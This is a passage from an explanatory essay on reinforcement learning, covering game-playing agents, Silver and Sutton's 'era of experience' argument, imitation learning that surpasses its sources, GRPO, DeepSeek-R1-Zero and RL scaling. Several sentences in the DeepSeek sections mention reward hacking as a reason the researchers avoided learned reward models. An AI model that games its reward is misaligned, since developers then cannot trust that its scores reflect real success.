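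DeepMind tried to provide a richer environment with XLand, also from 2021. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and goals within them, such as holding one object or keeping an opponent away from another. The final agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could then score in nearly all new games that a person could play, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, without further training. This was progress on Irpan's complaint that RL agents learn one task and nothing else. However, every game had the same physics and the same kinds of object and goal, so the agents learned nothing they could use for tasks such as writing a letter or folding a shirt.

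A year later, DeepMind's Gato used one network to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. Gato learned by imitation, predicting recorded text and actions the way a language model predicts words. Many of the recordings came from specialised agents that had learned by RL, and Gato often performed worse than those agents.

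### Problems with an exact score

AlphaZero's method transferred best to problems that researchers could turn into a game. The clearest example is AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced in October 2022. It searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers used throughout computing. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices needs eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. Applied twice, it multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

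DeepMind represented matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of numbers. On each move, the player subtracts a simple array, built from three lists of numbers, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A finished game gives a correct algorithm, and because each move corresponds to one multiplication, a shorter game gives a faster one. AlphaTensor used a network and tree search adapted from AlphaZero and lost a point for every move. It found a 47-move solution for 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

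This problem had exact rules, an instant simulator and an indisputable score. It had no opponent, and random play would almost never have reached zero, so DeepMind generated easier examples by working backwards, adding up random sets of moves to get starting positions with known solutions. Few practical problems can be reversed this easily. The bibliography *'AlphaGo' directory* lists similar attempts to use AlphaZero's approach to control quantum systems and search for mathematical proofs, where a computer can also score the results.

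In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved what Hassabis had hoped for in protein folding, and Fortune presented it as the fulfilment of that conversation with Silver. But AlphaFold didn't learn as AlphaGo did. ZME Science (2018) reported that the first version used different learning procedures, and the 2020 version learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. Each structure could take years of work and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to DeepMind (2020). AlphaFold could not have produced this evidence by playing against itself, because there was no practical simulator to reveal a protein's true shape.

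### Why researchers turned to language models

By 2020, language models offered a more efficient way to build a system that could do many tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, nearly five times as much as it used for OpenAI Five, which could play only part of one video game, Dota 2. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, summarise and write simple programs, often after seeing only a few examples in its instructions. It was far from world-champion level at anything, but fair writing and translation were more useful to most potential users than superb Dota play.

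Silver and Sutton, who had more reason than most to defend the game-playing agents, reached a similar verdict in 2025. They wrote that these agents never moved from simulation, where problems are closed and have one precisely defined reward, to reality, where problems are open-ended and have many seemingly ill-defined rewards. Human text offered examples of an immense range of tasks, so the field largely gave up on learning from experience. In their view, systems thereby lost the valuable ability to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero had done in chess.

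### Which expectations failed

The results gave little support to the hope that self-play alone would lead to general intelligence. Self-play produced superb specialists, and even the XLand agents operated only in the kind of world they had trained in. The more general systems came from imitation. This also weakens Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero, because human knowledge was unnecessary in Go but still needed in StarCraft, and language models got their breadth from it. A single network trained to predict text acquired a surprising amount of broad ability, which counts against Hanson's prediction that such ability would require complicated combinations of many tools.

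Some of the other hopes came true later. Developers now use RL as a fine-tuning step for language models, as Irpan suggested, and his complaint that RL had almost no practical uses is long out of date. OpenAI's prediction about self-play is harder to judge. RL did become a core part of powerful AI systems, but in RLVR a model usually attempts problems from a fixed collection and has no opponent.

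Like the original AlphaGo, AlphaStar began by imitating human play, which makes it a closer precedent for language models than AlphaGo Zero. It was also penalized for moving far from that starting point. Imitation solved AlphaStar's exploration problem. Pretraining does much the same for a language model, which can already solve some of the problems it meets in RLVR and so has successes to learn from. AlphaStar didn't surpass the best humans, but a human starting point doesn't rule that out, since AlphaGo Master had one too and did surpass them. DeepMind also stopped training AlphaStar after 44 days, during which its main agents had been improving steadily.

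Pretraining may also make agents less narrow. OpenAI Five had no knowledge outside Dota, so nothing it learned there could have helped it draft a contract. A language model uses the same network for contracts and mathematics, so practice at one might improve the other. Results from the game-playing agents don't show how often this happens, because none of them started with such broad knowledge.

AlphaStar's training suggests that a good start leaves much of the work to be done. Human replays brought it to the level of a strong amateur. The rest of its improvement took weeks of games in a fast simulator, against opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses, and every game ended with a winner. A language model that already writes competent business plans has a similar start, but it can't quickly test a thousand companies to see which ones survive.

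## The argument that experience removes the limits of human data

Silver and Sutton made the best-known case for a human-data ceiling in April 2025, in an essay written for an MIT Press book. They divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, when agents mastered games, and an era of human data, which produced language models. They say an era of experience is about to begin, and they hope it will combine the game-playing agents' ability to discover things with the breadth of language models.

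The essay makes its case informally. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. In mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will have.
2. A system that imitates people, or learns from their ratings, can't go far beyond what people already know.
3. The data an agent generates by acting gets better as the agent does, so this source doesn't run out.
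4. The world is full of grounded rewards, which measure what an action led to and don't depend on anyone's opinion of it beforehand.

Silver and Sutton conclude that agents learning mostly from experience will surpass people in many domains. Their argument depends least on the shortage of human data, because if imitation limits what a system can achieve, even an endless supply of human text wouldn't remove that limit. The shortage mainly explains why developers might change their methods now.

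### Four features of an experiential agent

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways. One is that they would learn from long streams of experience. A chatbot carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next, but the language tutor they imagine would follow one student for years, notice gaps in the student's knowledge and change its teaching methods. It could also choose lessons that are frustrating in the short term, such as a month of grammar, if they help the student in the long term.

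The agents would also act on the world directly, by running code, operating a computer, or controlling a telescope or laboratory robot, and observe the results. Language models already do much of this on computers.

Agents that learn from experience would have grounded rewards, meaning rewards based on the consequences of their actions. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and says it was delicious is reporting the recipe's result, while an expert who scores the recipe without tasting the cake is only predicting it.

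Finally, the agents would not have to reason as people do. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. In their example, an agent trained on expert reasoning from a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. In their view, people moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and an agent would have to do the same. They suggest giving the agent a world model, which learns to predict the effects of its actions, much like the model MuZero used for board games. They concede that systems that abandon human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

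A system can have some of these features without the others. A language model that practises programming with a test suite has a reward grounded in what its code does, but it works in short episodes and usually stops learning when the developer releases it.

### Whether useful human data is running out

Silver and Sutton give no figures for how much data remains or to support their statement that progress from supervised learning is "demonstrably slowing". Others had reached a similar view. Ilya Sutskever was already talking about "peak data" in 2024, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

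"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that AI is running out of data that would improve a strong agent, which is a more careful claim than saying it is running out of text. Another million worked solutions to school algebra problems would not help a model that can already solve such problems. The supply of useful data can therefore shrink as models improve, even while people keep writing.

But the usefulness of data also depends on the learner. Mathematicians become experts after reading a tiny fraction of the text that a language model is trained on, so the existing literature probably contains a lot that current methods fail to extract. Developers can also pay experts to write new material. The premise is plausible if it means that more pretraining of the same kind brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that models have little left to learn from human data.

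### How far copying can go

Chess provides a direct counterexample to the claim that imitators can't surpass their sources. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess server. The models learned only to predict the next characters in a game's record, without being given the rules or rewarded for winning. Each model was trained only on games by players below a certain rating.

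Suppose *k* players contributed equally to the data, and player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). A perfect imitator learns the average,

*f*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

If the model picks moves at random with these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards, so it can't exceed the best player's. This is the strict form of the ceiling. But a developer can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it departs from its most probable move. Near zero, the model almost always plays that move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

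In an invented example, ten players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder that no other player makes. A model trained to imitate them gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of the ten blunders 6%. At normal temperature the model is no better than the players, but at a temperature near zero it plays the best move every time. If all ten players made the same blunder, the model would give it a probability of 60% and, at low temperature, make it every time.

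In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. On the Elo scale, which is similar to the one Lichess uses, a 500-point lead means winning about 95% of games. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions in which the vote avoided a serious mistake.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500, however, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were too similar. In common positions, the stronger players' moves varied less, so a vote among them corrected less. The researchers write that one can think of a 1,000-rated player as a noisy 1,500-rated player, but not of a 1,500-rated player as a noisy 2,000-rated one. They also say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. AlphaZero, which learned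 from the results of its own games, kept improving until it beat the strongest chess programs.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two ways besides voting that a model can outdo its sources. They study all three with simulated experts who write about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can also gain from specialists, as long as people write more about subjects they understand. Finally, it can combine knowledge that no single person has. If one author knows where a chemist was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model trained on both may be able to name the river in the chemist's birthplace.

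A model that copies people can therefore do better than the best individual. Its limit is closer to what all its sources could work out together if their separate errors cancelled out. Such a model could make some discoveries, since one way people make them is by connecting facts from distant fields. But copying doesn't help with a mistake that nearly everyone shares or a skill that nobody has. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer new variations over some of the professionals' standard corner sequences, while a vote among professionals would have kept the standard ones.

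### The ceiling from human raters

Human raters can also limit a system by rejecting good moves that look like mistakes. In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unconventional that the experts commenting on the game were sure it was a mistake, but it proved to be a key to winning. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, points out that human evaluators might have given the move a thumbs-down. Training on such ratings would then have made moves like it rarer.

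Recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Most readers can tell that one story is better than another without being able to write either. A system that learns from people's ratings, rather than by imitating examples they produce, can therefore exceed its raters' own level. Ratings fail, however, when raters mistake a good idea for a bad one.

Silver and Sutton say that relying on human judgement of this kind "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling". Their claim is most convincing when people have to judge an action before its results are known. The same commentators would have rated move 37 highly after the game. The rater's knowledge at the time limits the system, so a person who waits for the outcome can supply as good a reward as an instrument.

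RLVR with an answer key written by people is an intermediate case. The model can earn the reward by reaching the key's answer through a method that every rater would have disliked. But if the key is wrong, training penalizes the model for giving the correct answer. Such errors should be rare in arithmetic but more common in medicine, where a new large trial may overturn today's accepted answer.

### Whether experience can take over

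Silver and Sutton's main example of data that improves with the agent is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. By contrast, Silver and Sutton expect a strong agent to quickly outgrow synthetic data from a fixed procedure.

The premise holds where an agent has both a reliable reward and a continuing supply of harder tasks. Self-play in Go had both, because the rules determined the winner and an improving opponent kept the games difficult. Without a reward to separate good answers from bad, a language model retrained on all its own answers mostly learns to keep doing what it already does, however many it generates. A model practising on a fixed set of problems has a reliable reward but no source of harder ones. Once it solves every problem, all its attempts earn the same reward, and it learns as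 little as it would if every attempt failed.

The premise about grounded rewards has a similar gap. Measurements are plentiful, but an agent can learn only from those that its actions noticeably change. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, an agent proposes materials and receives a simulated strength for each, so it can tell which design produced which result. In another, an agent that aims to reduce global warming learns from measured carbon dioxide levels. Those levels depend on billions of people, so the effect of one suggestion would almost always be too small to detect.

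A measurement may also change clearly in response to the agent's actions and still be a poor guide to what the user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to adjust the reward over time.

### Silver and Sutton's separate projects

Both authors have since founded companies to pursue learning from experience, and the companies have chosen noticeably different methods.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. It aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin write that the method uses no pretraining,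 imitation or human data, only an agent learning "in a world built to teach it".

This goes further than the 2025 essay, which called for agents that learn "predominantly" from experience and cited AlphaProof, which used human proofs, as a model. Huang and Lin support the stricter policy with the history of Go, writing that removing human data and relying on self-play raised the system's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Master, which began with human games, came close to that level, and some of the gain came from a better network design. StarCraft is a less encouraging precedent, because AlphaStar, which three of Ineffable's new cofounders worked on, needed human games to get started.

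The "world built to teach it" is presumably a simulation, since the job site Fast AI Jobs lists a post at Ineffable titled *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. If so, the company will have to move from simulation to reality, the step at which, by Silver and Sutton's own account, the game-playing agents got stuck. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulated world, it would find the laws that the programmers had put there. Finding them could still teach it how to investigate an unfamiliar world, which would be valuable if the skill transfers, but to learn real physics it would need real experiments or human records of them.

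Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for founding modern reinforcement learning. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview with the two founders, reports their view that synthetic data is "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's picture of the world is always an approximation and has to keep changing, and no simulator can be good enough to replace the world.

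Sutton also says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He thinks a major part of what they lack is the ability to keep learning, which he considers so basic that the phrase "continual learning" shouldn't be necessary. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, but he calls this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable".

The lab shares its name with Sutton's Oak (Options and Knowledge) architecture. As the commentator Raymond Uzwyshyn explains it, the agent builds features from its experience and uses them to set itself subtasks. It learns an extended behaviour, or option, for each subtask. It then learns to predict what each option leads to, and finally plans with whole options. A robot might plan in terms of "open the door" rather than individual motor movements.

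The difference in resources is just as large. PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) announces that the company will use one of the largest clusters of a new type of Nvidia chip on Google Cloud. Oak Lab aims for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Silver's plan keeps one of AlphaGo Zero's great advantages, a world that can run as fast as the hardware allows. Sutton's plan gives that up, so it needs an agent that can learn much more from each experience.

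Neither represents the mainstream. The large laboratories still start with human text and add RL afterwards. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, think language models can achieve a great deal. It also describes people closer to Silver's view. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to look for approaches beyond language models. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found his own company and considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces.

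### What short timelines add to the argument

The essay gives no date for superhuman AI, but its premises can support a forecast that transformative AI is only a few years away. If experience removes the limits of human data, progress need not slow down as models approach the level of the people they learned from. Developers also need not wait for new methods if the necessary ones already exist.

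The essay supports the point about methods, with a qualification. Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a powerful enough foundation. But when Sutton later announced Oak Lab, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). New ideas may come quickly, but nobody can schedule them the way a company schedules the construction of a data centre. Huang and Lin, who have invested in Silver's version, call the timeline to superintelligence uncertain. The thesis that experience is the way past human ability is therefore compatible with long timelines, and Sutton's view that current methods need new ideas is a reason to expect them.

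Short timelines also need a fifth premise, that the gains from RL spread beyond tasks a program can check, at least far enough to automate AI research. Suppose 30% of the work in an economy is checkable and AI reduces the time it takes to zero. If people have to do the rest as before, the same workforce produces 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 times as much. Greater ability at the checkable work couldn't raise output further, because the time spent on it is already zero. That would be an enormous boom, but much smaller than an industrial revolution. If AI could take over 95% of the work, output would be 20 times as high.

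None of the essay's four premises implies the fifth. Finding a grounded reward for each kind of work would be slow, so short timelines depend mainly on skills transferring from one kind of work to another. If practice at mathematics and programming taught a model to plan, notice its own errors and persist with a hard problem, the model might use those skills to run a negotiation or design a school curriculum. When the essay appeared, The Decoder called generalisation perhaps the biggest challenge for RL, especially on problems with no clear right answer. It noted that the reasoning models of the time were much better than earlier ones at mathematics but not necessarily at creative tasks or factual knowledge.

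Those were early models, and later ones may transfer more. A good test would be to give one of two copies of the same pretrained model extra RL on mathematics and code alone, then compare the copies on tasks that resemble neither subject. Improvement in a commercial model is weaker evidence of transfer because its developer has usually changed the pretraining, the human examples and the range of RL tasks at the same time.

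## What replaces tree search when a language model learns by trial and error

AlphaGo Zero improved because its tree search chose better moves than its network could alone, and the network learned to copy them. Most developers who train language models with RL don't use tree search. Instead, the model writes several complete answers to the same problem, a verifier checks each one, and training makes the correct answers more likely.

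This too is a policy improvement step. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts. If the developer discards the wrong answers, everything left is correct, so the model has something better than its own average to copy. If the model gives answer *y* to problem *x* with probability π(*y*|*x*), and succeeds with probability *p*, the filtered answers follow the policy

π′(*y*|*x*) = π(*y*|*x*) / *p* for correct answers, and 0 for wrong ones

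If the filter keeps 25% of the model's answers, a correct solution that the model wrote 5% of the time makes up 5 / 25, or 20%, of the filtered answers. A solution the model never writes stays at 0%, which is one reason researchers dispute whether RL only makes the model more likely to write solutions the base model can already produce.

A comment on *Planning in LLMs*, an essay comparing language models with AlphaGo, suggests asking where the improvement comes from in any self-training scheme. AlphaZero improved by searching a perfect simulator of the game. When a language model learns from its own sampled answers, the improvement comes from the verifier, which provides information the model lacked about which answers were right.

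### From expert iteration to GRPO

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a paper on the board game Hex, named the general method "expert iteration" five months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. A slow "expert", such as a network assisted by search, makes good choices. A fast "apprentice" network learns to copy its choices, and the improved apprentice then makes the expert better.

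Zelikman and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a similar loop to teach language models to reason without search. They showed a model a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for many problems. When it got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They then fine-tuned the model on all the reasoning that reached correct answers, and repeated the process. The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) explains.

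The loop needs a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a guess is right half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning passes the filter.

STaR learns only from reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also learns from wrong answers. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and the verifier gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

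*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets two right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

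The full objective, averaged over the group, is

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β · KL

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer adds nothing further to the objective once it is 20% more likely, which keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. The last term is the usual penalty for moving far from a reference model.

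PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, compares each result with the prediction of a learned value function. GRPO has no value function and compares each result with the group's average instead. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give two reasons for dropping the value function. The network that computes it is usually about as large as the language model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because a model that reasons at length may later revise or contradict what it has written, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a half-finished answer.

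GRPO assigns credit crudely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so one mistake at the end of an excellent argument makes the whole argument less likely. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its search provided a training target for every move.

### Problems that teach nothing

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The chance of a useful group therefore depends on how often the model succeeds:

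| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 8 attempts include both a success and a failure | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 2 |
| 10% | 57% | 10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000 |

The bottom row is for a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes any success is 1 − 0.9999⁸, or about 0.08%, so about one group in 1,250 would be useful. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes about 100 million tokens per success on average.

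AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of suitable difficulty because it played against itself, and equal players each win about half their games at any level. A theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the prover's skill, so a weak model may fail every attempt and have no successes to learn from. Developers therefore depend on pretraining to lift the success rate above zero, and on problems of suitable difficulty, which some now get from a second model that proposes them.

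Problems also stop being useful as the model improves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they excluded groups with identical rewards from the training calculation. It also helped to permanently remove any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The nearest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without the usual fine-tuning on human examples. It instructed the model only to reason first and then answer, in a fixed format.

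The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program rewarded correct final answers and separately rewarded the right format. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically, and avoided using a learned reward model because they feared reward hacking. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The researchers set a small penalty for moving away from the reference model and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so training could move the model far from its starting point.

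After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human contestant's. In programming contests, R1-Zero outperformed about 80% of human competitors. It was therefore a strong competitor in these contests but far from superhuman, unlike AlphaGo Zero in Go.

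R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero had similar amounts of practice. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run. But AlphaGo Zero's search produced a training target for every move, or nearly a billion at 200 moves a game, while R1-Zero received one correctness score per answer.

The "Zero" in the name means that DeepSeek gave the model no human examples of reasoning after pretraining. By then it had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that pretraining enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. People also wrote many of the problems and their answers. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, began with random moves and generated all its own positions.

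To check whether the model had learned to reason from other AI systems' output, they repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME, while the version with ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.9%. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to reason better without examples from earlier reasoning models, though the model still needs human text.

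The starting model matters a lot. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that RL needs a large base model, but Qwen2-Math learned with only 7 billion parameters, probably because its specialised mathematical training gave it enough early successes to learn from.

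R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built another model, R1, and first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. At that stage R1 scored 59.0% on AIME, but further training, including more RL, raised its score to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero's. The examples did no lasting harm, at least in mathematics, much as training on human games had not kept AlphaGo Master from becoming superhuman.

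### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried to follow AlphaGo more closely. One approach used a learned model to score and reward individual reasoning steps. This would have solved the problem of crude credit, but Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels could be unreliable and people could not label enough steps by hand. Finally, they say that such a model inevitably leads to reward hacking and that retraining it takes extra resources.

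The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers split answers into parts so that the program could explore different continuations, and guided the search with a value model trained in advance. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process, as DeepMind had done in Go.

DeepSeek tried tree search with a language model, but the number of possible continuations was far too large. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, whereas a language model has around 100,000 possible tokens at every step and may write thousands of them. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but then the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. A value model also guided every step of the search, so its errors made the answers worse, and DeepSeek couldn't get it to improve steadily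 through training. AlphaGo Zero could learn the value of late positions from exact scores and work backwards, but an unfinished argument in English has no comparable sequence of well-defined positions.

Guo and colleagues say these failures don't prove that the methods can't work. Tree search did improve answers when they used it with an existing value model and didn't train on the results. DeepMind's AlphaProof combines reinforcement learning with tree search in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step.

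AlphaGo Zero also used search to choose its moves during play. Reasoning models do something similar by writing at length before they answer. During R1-Zero's training, words that suggest reconsidering, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. The model learned to check its work, go back and try other approaches because doing so more often led to correct answers.

This works better than making many separate attempts, which can't build on one another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, scored 9.3% on AIME, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised this only to 13.4%. R1 also adjusts its effort to the problem, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. But it explores less systematically than a tree search and can follow a mistaken idea for a whole answer.

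### How little each attempt teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information during most of pretraining. In RL, a yes-or-no reward gives it at most 1 bit for an entire answer, which is often more than 10,000 tokens long. The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it gets an average of 0.08 bits. For tasks that take a million tokens, RL provides less than a millionth of a bit per token.

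By this measure, R1-Zero's 5.3 million verdicts contained at most 0.7 megabytes of information. At three bits per token, the base model's 14.8 trillion training tokens would contain about 5.5 terabytes. The much smaller amount from the verdicts raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold, which suggests that most of the necessary knowledge was already in the base model.

DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models also show the advantage of denser information. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL. The same base model scored 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, which let it learn from every token. Learning from a stronger model's output was much more effective than RL alone, but it required the stronger model to be trained first.

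Ord acknowledges several limits to his argument. He calculates the most a model could learn, which may be more than it actually learns. Rewards for partial success could provide more than one bit, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than thousands about the wording of a forum comment. His best guess is that RL still makes models very good at the tasks a developer chooses, but brings less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with more pretraining. If he is right, short timelines are less likely, because they depend on skills spreading beyond the training tasks.

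### How gains grow with computing power

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how results improve with longer RL. They trained mostly on mathematics problems and tested the models on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. The share of correct answers, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

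*C* is the computing power used, *R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling. The model has made half its total gain when *C* reaches *C*_mid, and *B* controls how quickly the rest follows. With *B* = 2, close to the value for their best method in one comparison, the model has made 90% of the gain when *C* is three times *C*_mid and 99% when it is ten times.

The curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. The training recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of about 61% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Other recipes levelled off lower, sometimes for mundane reasons. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

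These ceilings apply to a fixed model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, not to RL in general. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computation.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord drew a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's published charts. Giving o1 100 times as much computing power to think about each question raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but using 100 times as much for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much computing power. Combining this with estimates of how thinking time compares with pretraining, Ord calculated that RL would need about a million times as much computing power to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next.

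At first, developers used so little RL that they could greatly increase it without adding much to the total computing power needed for training. R1-Zero's RL took only 3.75% as much computing power as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. But Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL at the leading companies was approaching the computing power used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. He expected further increases to become impractical after only one or two more of these steps.

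His estimate comes mostly from one company's charts. In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) called the data on RL scaling thin and noted that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The small amount of information per attempt also doesn't fully explain the slow gains. If RL were equally inefficient throughout training, every gain would take more computing power by the same factor, but a tenfold increase in computing power would still produce the same improvement. To explain the slow gains, the computing power needed per bit of information has to rise during training, as it may when a model's answers get longer.

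*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such curves hold outside mathematics. It compared the S-shaped curve with one that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same gain. Meta had reported the second kind for its Muse Spark model. Both curves fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When the researchers continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computing power, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. A good fit early in training therefore can't show whether performance will level off later.

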